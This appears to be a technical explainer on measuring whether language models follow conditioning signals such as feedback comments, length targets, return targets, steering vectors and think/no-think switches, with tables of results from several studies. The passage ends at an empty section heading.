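Qualities such as coherence or unnecessary detail have no simple formula, so researchers often ask another language model to judge them. The judge's accuracy varies by attribute. For attributes that do have formulas, Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two versions of a text had more of the attribute, and compared its choices with the formulas' results. The two agreed 84% of the time on length, 73% on reading difficulty and formality, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. Guessing would give about 50%. Where they disagreed, the judge could be wrong or the formula could be a weak measure.

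Human readers also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. SteerScope takes its judge prompts from an earlier benchmark, in which GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.57 between the human raters. This supports using the judge, but the evidence comes from five people who rated 30 texts each. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge matched the human consensus on fluency 73% of the time.

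A judge may also be biased if it is told what the answer was supposed to be like. The SteerScope judge has to be given the target concept to look for it, and it might then accept a very faint trace. Yang and colleagues partly control for this by scoring the unsteered model's answers for the same concept and reporting how much steering raises the score. Their fluency judge is given only the text, not the concept or the question.

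In an FCP test, the judge shouldn't see the comment, because it might agree with a claim that an answer is "incoherent and incomplete". It should instead answer the same neutral question about every response, such as "How much of this solution is unnecessary?", with responses from all four conditions in random order.

Using GPT-5-nano as the judge would raise a different problem, because it also wrote the training comments. If it tends to label answers that contain code as incoherent, the FCP will learn to write code when the comment includes "incoherent", and GPT-5-nano will then rate the result as incoherent. This agreement shows that the FCP has learned how GPT-5-nano labels answers, which is the right test of following the data, but not that the answers have the qualities the labels describe.

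GPT-5-nano's scores can also diverge from other measures of quality. During online training, it scored the FCP's answers lower than those of the GRPO-trained model, although the two models were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the FCP was not exploiting the scorer's preferences. To test whether the FCP follows the words, a tester should have human readers or an unrelated model judge its answers. If GPT-5-nano rates the answers as incoherent and the independent judges do not, the problem is probably in the training comments, which the FCP may have learned correctly.

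## Graded signals and control on individual prompts

The four FCP comments differ in kind, so comparing them can show that a comment has an effect but not whether the model follows an amount. Testing that requires a signal with several ordered levels, such as a requested length or score. Two levels are too few, because a straight line fits any two points and the right order could easily be due to chance. If the signal had no effect, the averages for two levels would fall in the right order by chance half the time, and those for five levels once in 120 times.

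### Requested and achieved values

Suppose a user can ask a model for an answer of a certain length. A tester picks several lengths, runs the same questions at each, and plots the average answer length against the length requested. If the model does exactly what the user asks, the points lie on the line where the two are equal.

The *slope* of the plot is how much the achieved value rises for each unit added to the request. It comes from the straight line that best fits the points. With x for the requested value, y for the achieved value, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

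slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

A slope of 1 means a full response, and a slope of 0 means no response. *Rank correlation* depends only on the order of the values. The tester replaces each value with its rank and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if every higher request led to a higher value, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the requested and achieved values, whether the model overshot or undershot.

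The table shows three invented models, with lengths in tokens.

| Requested length | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 480 | 368 | 600 |
| 400 | 540 | 568 | 600 |
| 600 | 600 | 768 | 600 |
| 800 | 660 | 968 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 1,168 | 600 |
| **Slope** | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Rank correlation** | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| **Mean absolute error** | 168 | 168 | 240 |

Model A gets the order exactly right, but its slope is only 120,000 / 400,000 = 0.3, so requesting 200 more tokens adds just 60. Model B has the same mean absolute error because it always writes 168 tokens too many. A user can correct for that by requesting 168 fewer. Model A is harder to correct for, because a user who wants 1,000 tokens would have to request about 1,930, and the linear relationship may not hold that far. Model C ignores the request, so its error of 240 is a useful baseline for the other two.

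A comment such as "slightly verbose" doesn't include a target length, but a tester can use the average length of the training answers with that kind of comment as the requested value. Without such a number, the tester can check only whether the lengths of the model's answers follow the order of the comments.

### Return-conditioned models

In reinforcement learning, the signal is often a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of Atari games and simulated robots. Before each action, the training sequence gave the return-to-go, which is the total reward the recorded run collected from that point on. At test time, the researchers supplied a target return instead and subtracted each reward as the model earned it. An FCP works on the same principle, with a comment in place of the number.

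Chen and colleagues plotted achieved returns against a wide range of target returns. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found much weaker control on other data. On one set of recordings of a four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer far overshot every target. Its return-to-go, the reward it still had to collect, fell almost in a straight line to far below zero, as if it had no effect on the model's actions. The researchers traced this to attention, the mechanism that weights how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The weights add up to one, and in the model's first attention layer most of the weight went to the tokens describing the robot's state, leaving little for the return tokens.

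Low attention in one layer doesn't prove that the target had no influence, but changing the design reduced the error. The new model, RADT, processes the returns separately and feeds them into every state and action. Across 12 simulated-robot datasets, the mean absolute error fell from 19.5 to 10.8, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100.

Yang and Zhang (2026) changed the training instead in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. Their model, Q-ALIGN DT, learns alongside a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Training penalises the model whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated reward. This penalty enforces only the order of the responses, so the model still has to learn the amounts by imitating the recorded data.

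The table compares the two studies on the nine datasets they share. Tanaka and colleagues report absolute error, while Yang and Zhang report root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight. "Medium" data comes from one moderately skilled controller, "medium-replay" data from the whole training history of such a controller, and "medium-expert" data from both a moderately skilled controller and an expert one.

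| Dataset | 2024 study: Decision Transformer | 2024 study: RADT | 2026 study: Decision Transformer | 2026 study: RADT | 2026 study: Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 12.2 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 8.1 | 4.0 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
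| Hopper, medium | 16.3 | 6.5 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Walker, medium | 23.6 | 10.8 | 30.7 | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 17.0 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 12.9 | 4.8 | 16.9 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 17.2 | 11.0 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

Q-ALIGN DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT had the lowest on the other two. Removing an extra layer from the network raised the error by 2 to 5 points, so part of the gain came from that layer.

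A model that ignores its target provides a baseline for judging these errors. With the seven evenly spaced targets in the 2024 study, a model that always scored 50 would have a mean absolute error of 28.6. Both models had larger errors than that on HalfCheetah's medium data. In the 2026 study, if the targets evenly covered a scale from 0 to 100, always scoring 50 would give an RMSE of 28.9, almost the same as the Decision Transformer's 29.2. Yang and Zhang also observed that earlier models hardly responded to the target on HalfCheetah.

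The 2021 plots looked better partly because the robot tests behind them used medium-replay data, where the Decision Transformer's errors were also fairly low in the 2024 study. Medium-replay data comes from a controller's training history, which contains poor runs as well as good ones, so the model can learn what distinguishes them. Data from a single fixed controller has a narrower range of returns.

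A high score under the most favourable signal is poor evidence of control. When researchers requested high returns, QT, a method that favours actions with high estimated rewards, scored a total of 808.6 points on the nine datasets, compared with 685.4 for the Decision Transformer. But across the full range of targets, QT's average RMSE was 34.2, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer.

### Targets outside the training range

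RADT's error on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data was 1.8 in one study and 50.2 in the other. Different targets are a likely reason, though the studies also used different scales and error measures. Tanaka and colleagues chose targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in the training data. Yang and Zhang's targets ranged from the benchmark's minimum return to its maximum, which probably included returns far above those in this dataset.

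A model can interpolate between training examples for targets inside the training range, but the data doesn't determine what it should do beyond that range. Achieved values may keep rising, level off or become erratic. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues sometimes got higher returns than any in the training data by requesting them. Levelling off can be the best possible response, since no player can win Pong by more than 21 points. A tester should therefore calculate the slope from targets inside the training range and report results for targets outside it separately.

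Applying a familiar signal to a new task is another kind of extrapolation. Yang and Zhang tested models trained to run fast on holding particular speeds, converting each speed into a target return by linear interpolation. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142.3 on average and the Decision Transformer scored −764.6, where values closer to zero are better. Methods trained on the speed task itself scored between −273.6 and −38.6.

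### Numerical length targets in language models

Language models respond to numerical requests to some extent without special training. Verma told two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems under a given number of tokens.

| Requested limit | Qwen3-8B, average used | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

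Both models reasoned longer when the limit was higher, with slopes of about 0.36 and 0.21. For Qwen3-8B, the effect weakened at higher limits, which a single slope doesn't show. The first increase in the limit added 234 tokens of reasoning, and the second, twice as large, added only 68.

A tester has to decide whether the requested length is a target or an upper limit before choosing an error measure. A response that stays under a limit has obeyed it, though Verma counts the 735 tokens as a 28% undershoot. The clearer failure is at 256 tokens, where 82.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses exceeded the limit, compared with 15.7% at 1,024.

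Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to hit an exact target. They added an instruction such as "Think for 512 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with the number drawn at random from 100 to 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, so it still beats a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

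Aggarwal and Welleck tested the model at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Their main error measure takes the average length of the responses, subtracts the target and divides by the target. On mathematics it came to about 3%. But long and short responses cancel out in this measure. If half the responses to a 1,000-token request had 800 tokens and the other half had 1,200, the measure would be zero even though every response missed by 20%. Misses don't cancel out in the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which they report in an appendix.

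| Task | Mean error | RMSE | Mean error after further training | RMSE after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

On mathematics, 500 more training steps cut the RMSE by almost half, while the mean error rose slightly, so the mean error alone would not have shown the improvement. The stricter control seemed to lower accuracy slightly at high token counts, perhaps because the model had less freedom to reason longer on hard problems.

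The length training did not include the other two task types, so the larger errors there show how well control carries over to new tasks. All four test lengths lie inside the training range, so the results don't cover new target lengths. On MMLU, the errors were largest for long target lengths, probably because factual questions need little reasoning.

Later work often treats the requested length as a maximum. *BudgetThinker* (2025) bases its reward penalty on the difference between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length, and penalises going over more heavily than falling short. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training first with L1's exact-length reward and then with its maximum-length reward. The training used only five limits, doubling from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, so a request for 3,000 tokens would test whether the model can interpolate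 between limits used in training.

Software can also enforce a token limit by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that this gave more direct control than stating the limit in the prompt, which was unreliable. Enforcement is the better method for a user who needs to cap costs, but it has to be off in a controllability test. Otherwise, the output could stay within the limit even if the number in the prompt had no effect on the model.

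### Effects on individual prompts

A good slope can coexist with failures on many prompts, because every point on the plot is an average. The *per-prompt effect* is the change in the measured attribute on a single prompt:

effect on prompt i = value with the signal − value without it

With a graded signal, the tester can calculate a slope for each prompt. The *wrong-way fraction* is the share of prompts whose scores move opposite to the intended direction. If a signal meant to raise a score raises it by 3 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 2 on 40, the average effect is +1, but the wrong-way fraction is 40%.

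The published FCP results put only an upper limit on this fraction. Under the has-code comment, 25.7% of answers contained no code, and any of those problems might have had a code answer under the neutral comment, so the wrong-way fraction between these two comments could be anywhere from 0 to 25.7%. For accuracy, the wrong-way fraction between the fully positive and fully negative comments can't exceed 17.1%, because the FCP solved only that share of problems under the negative comment.

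Random sampling can also make a comment appear to have the wrong effect. If a problem has a 50% chance of a code answer under either comment, a single pair of answers, one under each comment, will appear to move the wrong way 25% of the time. A tester who samples answers should therefore generate many for each problem under each comment and compare the rates of code answers.

The most detailed evidence on wrong-way effects comes from steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its output towards a trait. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested them on 40 datasets of two-option questions, where only one answer showed the trait. They measured the model's raw score for that answer minus its score for the other at seven steering strengths, and fitted a slope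 for each question. Reading the scores directly avoids sampling noise.

On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, which is about what a push in a random direction would produce. The average effect can still be positive if the changes in the intended direction are larger than the changes in the opposite direction.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets the vector worked better when the trait answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though the two positions were balanced in the data used to make the vector. The vector had a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Breaking down the wrong-way fraction by such features can show whether a signal is partly controlling something else.

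Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause on 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced quite different vectors, but none was clearly more reliable than the others.

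Braun and colleagues found the best predictors of how well steering works in the training examples. A steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations for the trait answer and for the other answer. This average represents most of the individual differences well on datasets where they point in similar directions, but fits few of them where they are scattered. Closer agreement between the differences went with larger effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, as did a clearer separation between the two groups of activations along the vector's direction.

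More data of the same kind would probably not help, because vectors made from different samples of 200 or more examples were already almost identical. Braun (2026) develops the same experiments in a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. Both works rely on one fairly old model and two-option questions.

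The model can process the same FCP comment differently for each problem, so the comment isn't a fixed vector. Inconsistent training examples could still cause wrong-way effects. If incorrect answers contained more code than correct ones on 60% of the training problems and less on the other 40%, an unfavourable comment might raise the code ratio on average while lowering it on some kinds of problem. A tester comparing the paired training answers would find this only by checking each kind of problem separately.

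## Incomplete separation between conditions

A signal can change answers in the intended direction, but not by enough. Qwen3-8B is a hybrid model. A switch in the prompt selects either think mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, or no-think mode, where it should answer directly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) tested both modes on MATH500. The model scored 92.8% with an average of 4,384 tokens in think mode, and 82.9% with 958 tokens in no-think mode. The switch clearly works, but the no-think answers still contained 646 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually mean that a model is checking or revising its reasoning.

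*Leakage*, when behaviour that belongs to one condition appears under another, is slight in this case. The study's counts appear to be totals over ten answers per problem, because *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, reports matching per-answer averages for Qwen3-4B. If so, the 646 words come to about 0.13 per answer, compared with 16.7 in think mode. On AIME24, no-think answers contained 184 such words, or about 0.6 per answer.

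### Specialist models as the standard

A model with no think mode may still write reflection words such as "wait", so zero would be the wrong standard. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has only a non-thinking mode, averaged about two per answer on AIME24.

A better standard is a specialist model, which trains only on the data of one condition. If the conditions are fully separated, then for every condition c,

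P_conditioned(o | x, c) = P_specialist for c(o | x)

In theory, maximum likelihood training should produce this result, because both sides have the same target, the distribution of the training answers under c. But the conditions share the model's parameters, so training on one can change behaviour under another.

Leakage is a difference from the specialist in the direction of another condition's behaviour. To detect it, the tester needs to measure an attribute that distinguishes the conditions, such as length or reflection words. A hybrid model can also differ from the specialist for reasons other than leakage. For example, it trains on more mathematics in total, so its direct answers might be better.

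Specialists would also help interpret the FCP's results. Under the fully positive comment, 22.7% of its answers contained code. If a specialist trained only on answers with fully positive comments used code equally often, none of that code would be leakage. Luo and colleagues didn't train such a specialist, and their closest equivalent is the RFT model, which was trained only on correct answers. The FCP nearly matched it on MATH500, so few wrong answers seem to leak into the favourable condition.

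### The hybrid model and its specialists

Wang and colleagues compared a hybrid version of Qwen2.5-7B with a separate specialist model for each mode. The table shows the average number of reflection words per answer, calculated from their totals.

| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Length | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | No-think specialist | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
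| MATH500 | Hybrid, no-think | 77.4% | 2,971 | 12.9 |
| MATH500 | Hybrid, think | 86.1% | 4,539 | 21.1 |
| MATH500 | Think specialist | 86.7% | 4,341 | 19.8 |
| AIME24 | No-think specialist | 2.3% | 583 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Hybrid, no-think | 23.3% | 5,744 | 21.5 |
| AIME24 | Hybrid, think | 29.3% | 12,615 | 50.7 |
| AIME24 | Think specialist | 33.3% | 12,325 | 48.2 |

The hybrid's think mode is close to its specialist, but its no-think mode is not. One way to measure the leakage is to place the no-think mode on a scale between the two specialists:

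leakage share = (hybrid in no-think mode − no-think specialist) / (think specialist − no-think specialist)

For length on MATH500, this is (2,971 − 430) / (4,341 − 430), or 65%. The share for reflection words is also 65%. On AIME24, the shares are 44% for length and 45% for reflection words. One table in the revised paper shows a much smaller gap on AIME24, with 5% accuracy and 854 tokens for the hybrid in no-think mode. Those figures are identical to another model's results in the study, so they are probably a copying error.

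Since answer length and reflection-word count give almost the same share, the switch may have failed completely on about two thirds of the MATH500 answers and worked on the rest. Accuracy would then be about 53.1 + 0.65 × 33.6 = 74.9%, which is close to the actual 77.4%. This explanation fits AIME24 less well, where the same calculation predicts 16% and the actual accuracy is 23.3%. The averages could also come from a moderate amount of reasoning in every answer. Plotting the number of reflection words in each answer would distinguish the two cases.

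Llama 3.1 8B showed a different pattern, with the larger failure in think mode. The hybrid's no-think answers on MATH500 averaged 770 tokens, compared with 510 for the specialist, and contained only 0.2 reflection words each. In think mode, it scored 72.2%, compared with 85.5% for the think specialist. A test for leakage only in no-think mode would have missed this gap.

### What reflection words can miss

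To check that reflection words indicate reasoning, *Path-Lock Expert* used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as a judge to classify responses as having no reasoning, implicit reasoning or explicit reasoning. The word count had flagged some no-think answers from three Qwen3 models, and the judge found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of these, depending on the model and benchmark. The judge consistently found no reasoning in the control answers, which came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and contained no reflection words.

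The count therefore seems to give few false alarms. The check is less informative about reasoning the count misses, because it started from hybrid answers that already contained the words. The control answers on MATH500 averaged 703 tokens, so they probably included worked steps. If so, "no reasoning" meant that the answer contained no self-checking.

Training can remove reflection words from no-think answers without making the answers shorter. *Path-Lock Expert* describes a model trained on no-think examples that excluded reflection words. On GPQA-Diamond, its no-think answers averaged 3,857 tokens and 0.00 reflection words, while the original instruction-tuned model averaged 775 tokens. Testers should therefore report answer length along with the number of reflection words.

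### Training choices that reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues identified four factors that shorten no-think answers. The table shows their effects on Qwen2.5-7B's no-think mode on MATH500.

| Change in training | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Think and no-think answers from different questions (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
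| Two no-think examples per think example, instead of roughly one (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| A first phase with think examples only, then both kinds (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

The recommended recipe combines 140,000 examples with two-phase training. Compared with ordinary training on 80,000 examples, it reduced no-think length on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy hardly changed in either mode. About 60% of that reduction in length came from the larger dataset, which on its own brought the length down to 776 tokens.

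The recipe was less successful on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. No-think answers became about half as long, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the 66.3% of the original instruction-tuned model.

*Path-Lock Expert* changes the network instead. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token independently. The researchers gave each mode its own feed-forward parts and shared everything else. The resulting model, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 64.5% on MATH500 in no-think mode with 368 tokens, while a specialist trained on matched data scored 64.3% with 358 tokens, so separation was nearly complete. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary hybrid trained from the same base model, so it can't show that the separate feed-forward parts were responsible.

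Better evidence for the design comes from comparing two hybrid models trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME24, the one with separate parts averaged 0.35 reflection words per no-think answer, compared with 6.01 for the ordinary one. Its answers were less than half as long, and its accuracy was higher, at 44.7% versus 35.3%.

### Whether higher no-think accuracy is a benefit

In the comparison with specialists, leakage accompanied a 24-point gain in no-think accuracy on MATH500. That may be enough for someone who only wants right answers, but people usually choose a no-think mode to save time and tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.4% on MATH500 with 641 tokens, while the hybrid's no-think mode scored two points higher and used over four times as many tokens.

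The specialist's 53.1% is also well below the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A specialist shows what full separation would look like with its training data, but that data may teach a poor way of answering. A tester should therefore report distance from the specialist separately from answer quality.

Two studies from 2026 examined where gains in no-think accuracy come from. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in no-think mode. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it didn't discourage long responses. On 90 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and average response length rose from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens.

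To find out whether the model was reusing its think mode, they identified a small set of directions in its internal activations that distinguish the two modes. While the trained model generated answers, they reset its activations along those directions to the original model's values. If Y₀ is the original model's accuracy, Y₁ the trained model's accuracy and Y₂ the trained model's accuracy after the reset, then

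share of the gain removed = (Y₁ − Y₂) / (Y₁ − Y₀)

In this experiment, Y₀ was 18.9%, Y₁ was 41.1% and Y₂ was 24.4%, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting an equal number of directions chosen for their large overall variation removed 22% of it. With two answers per problem, the 75% is 30 of the 40 additional correct answers, so the exact figure is uncertain.

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) applied a similar method to three hybrid models and three training methods, removing only the shift along a single direction, the average difference between the two modes. In nine trained models that had become more accurate and moved towards think mode, removing this shift eliminated 42% to 79% of the accuracy gains. An equivalent change in a random direction had almost no effect. Liu and Honavar warn that one direction may not capture all the leakage, so the remaining gains are not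 necessarily improvements in direct answering.

These gains benefit users willing to wait, but they are weak evidence that a model has become better at answering without extended reasoning. They also make the switch between modes less useful. Plotting accuracy against response length for both modes would let users decide whether the extra tokens are worthwhile.

### Overlap between reasoning-effort levels

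The levels of a reasoning-effort setting can overlap considerably. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the setting changed average reasoning length by a factor of at most 1.5 in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.7 in Inkling. In gpt-oss-120b, going from medium to high alone lengthened reasoning about sixfold.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the effort setting had almost no effect on the length of reasoning about arithmetic. It proposes that the setting acts mainly as an upper limit, while training determines how much reasoning each problem receives. If so, similar answers to an easy sum at low and high effort are not leakage, because neither answer comes near the limit.

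*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed on some they had solved at lower effort. It recommends that providers specify what each level controls, including the number of tokens. Without that, a tester can measure how much two levels overlap but can't tell how much of the overlap is a failure.

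### When the question predicts the condition

Training data can also teach a model to ignore its signal. Suppose that every hard problem in the data came with the think switch and every easy one with the no-think switch. The model could then fit the data by judging difficulty alone, because the switch would add nothing to the question:

P(o | x, c) = P(o | x)

After this training, the model might reason at length about hard problems in either mode.

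The FCP could have had a milder version of this problem. If the base model solved a problem in seven of eight attempts and all eight answers went into the training data, the question alone would predict a correct answer 87.5% of the time. Luo and colleagues instead kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, so the question doesn't predict whether an answer is correct and the model has to use the comment.

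This balance applies only to correctness. If a problem invites code in both answers, the question still partly predicts the has-code comment.

For a hybrid model, the equivalent of the FCP's design is *paired* data, in which each question appears once with a think answer and once with a no-think answer. In *unpaired* data, the think and no-think answers are to different questions. Wang and colleagues found better no-think control with unpaired data, even though pairing should make the switch more important. The table gives average no-think length on MATH500, with accuracy in brackets.

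| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B, paired | Qwen2.5-7B, unpaired | Llama 3.1 8B, paired | Llama 3.1 8B, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 (60.1%) | 1,598 (54.3%) | 1,111 (49.1%) | 1,159 (51.7%) |
| 40,000 | 1,438 (62.1%) | 943 (61.8%) | 1,118 (53.9%) | 1,097 (54.3%) |
| 80,000 | 1,086 (63.2%) | 885 (56.1%) | 900 (55.2%) | 865 (56.3%) |

The effect is large for Qwen and almost absent for Llama. Qwen also lost 6 to 7 points of accuracy at two of the three sizes. That loss could be a sign of better separation, since the no-think specialist scored only 53.1%.

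The result doesn't necessarily contradict the argument for pairing. If researchers divide the questions between the modes at random, the type of question doesn't predict the mode, so a model could infer the mode from the question only by memorising individual questions. Unpaired data also contains about twice as many different questions for the same number of examples, which may improve control. Training on a long, reasoned answer may also make reasoning more likely whenever the same question appears, even in no-think mode.

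A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing three datasets with the same number of different questions: one with paired answers, one with questions divided at random and one with questions divided by difficulty. Wang and colleagues chose paired data for their own recipe because each question then supplies two examples, so the dataset can be larger.

A test set can hide the problem if it has the same imbalance as the training data. The table shows average answer lengths for two invented models.

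| Model | Easy, no-think | Easy, think | Hard, no-think | Hard, think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the switch | 300 | 2,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Follows only the difficulty | 500 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the tester uses no-think mode only for easy questions and think mode only for hard ones, the modes differ by 5,700 tokens for the first model and 4,500 for the second, so both models look controllable. A balanced test, which gives every question in both modes, shows that the switch has no effect on the second model.

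Even in a balanced test, length alone can be misleading, because hard questions need longer answers in any mode. The Qwen2.5-7B hybrid's no-think answers were almost twice as long on AIME24 as on MATH500, and the think specialist's were almost three times as long. The leakage share for length was lower on AIME24, at 44% compared with 65%, so the hybrid's longer answers there don't show that hard questions trigger its think mode. A tester therefore needs results from both specialists at each level of difficulty.

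## Whether the model uses the meaning of the signal

Even in a balanced test, a model can respond to its signal without using what the signal means. The FCP may have learned only that comments containing "incoherent" usually come before wrong answers, as it could have with a random code word. If so, it would fail when a user phrased a request in a new way. The four-condition test can't rule this out because, although the mathematics problems were new to the model, Luo and colleagues took all four comments from the training pool.

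### Four behavioural tests

The table compares three explanations of how an FCP responds to comments. A model that matches whole strings responds only to comments from its training. A model that matches words responds to familiar words wherever they appear, and a model that uses meaning responds to what the whole comment describes.

| Test | Example | If it matches whole strings | If it matches words | If it uses meaning |
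|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen paraphrase | "The argument wanders and stops halfway" in place of "Incoherent and incomplete" | Little effect | Little effect | Accuracy falls about as far as with the original |
| Negation | "Not incoherent and not incomplete" | Little effect | Accuracy falls, as if "not" were missing | Accuracy stays high |
| Arbitrary symbols | Training with "A" and "B" in place of favourable and unfavourable comments | As much control as with words | As much control as with words | Less control, or more training examples needed |
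| New combination | "Concise, with superfluous code" | The model acts as if it had one of the familiar comments, or unpredictably | Short answers with code | Short answers with code |

For the **paraphrase test**, the tester should search the training comments to make sure that the new wording doesn't appear there. Suitable paraphrases may already exist, because GPT-5-nano wrote two comments on each answer, one in the style of a professional reviewer ("Correct and clear") and one in the style of an ordinary user ("That looks right to me"). If an FCP trained only on the reviewer comments, the user comments could serve as paraphrases. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model on each style. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 35.3% with reviewer comments and 32.8% with user comments, so a model can learn from either style, but this doesn't show that learning one carries over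 to the other.

The **negation test** is harder to interpret, because a model may have trouble with negation in general. In Gumaan's tool-call experiments, explicitly telling the model not to repeat a failed call did not make the call less likely, perhaps because the instruction had to name the call. A tester can first ask the base model whether each negated comment is favourable. If the base model can't tell, a failure by the FCP is weak evidence about the feedback training.

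The **symbol test** requires a new training run because a symbol the model has never seen has no meaning to it under any of the three explanations.

The combination test separates whole-string matching from the other two explanations, but a model that only adds up the effects of familiar words will also pass. A tester can separate word matching from meaning with comments that use the same words in a different order, such as "wrong at first but correct by the end" and "correct at first but wrong by the end". Luo and colleagues argue that an FCP can merge feedback from different examples, as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining captions it has seen. They don't test this with new combinations of comments.

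### Arbitrary and reversed labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of meaningful and arbitrary signals, in *Learning From Failure*. They trained Llama 2 models on GPT-3.5's attempts at mathematics problems, adding a phrase to each problem to label the attempt as correct or incorrect. They then repeated the training with other pairs of labels. At test time, each model received the label that had accompanied correct attempts.

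| Kind of label | On correct attempts | On incorrect attempts | Average accuracy on four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | One string | Another string | 64.04% |
| General praise or criticism | "Good" | "Bad" | 63.91% |
| Natural | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | 63.55% |
| Reversed | "Incorrect" | "Correct" | 63.33% |
| Letters | "A" | "B" | 63.15% |

The scores differ by less than one point, and the random strings scored highest. A model that learned to associate "incorrect" with right answers did about as well when given that label as a model with the natural labels did when given "correct". Wang and colleagues conclude that labels help by separating good attempts from bad ones, whatever the labels mean.

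However, labels made little difference in these experiments. In the main test of the 7-billion-parameter model with 2,000 correct attempts, adding 10,000 unlabelled wrong attempts raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 63.4%. Labels added only another 1.25 points, so their wording could hardly have had a large effect. The researchers also didn't test the models with the label for incorrect attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much control any of the labels gave.

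In the toxicity experiment by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, readable phrases worked better than meaningless tokens, which suggests that the model did use the meaning of the phrases. The five toxicity grades were ordered, and familiar words may have helped the model learn the order.

Neither experiment closely resembles FCP training. A model trained with two fixed labels sees each one thousands of times and can learn from scratch what goes with it. Most free-form comments occur only a few times, so a model that treated each comment as an arbitrary string would learn very little from them. The FCP must therefore generalise across comments to some extent, but it could do this by matching individual words.

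### Evidence that meaning matters in training

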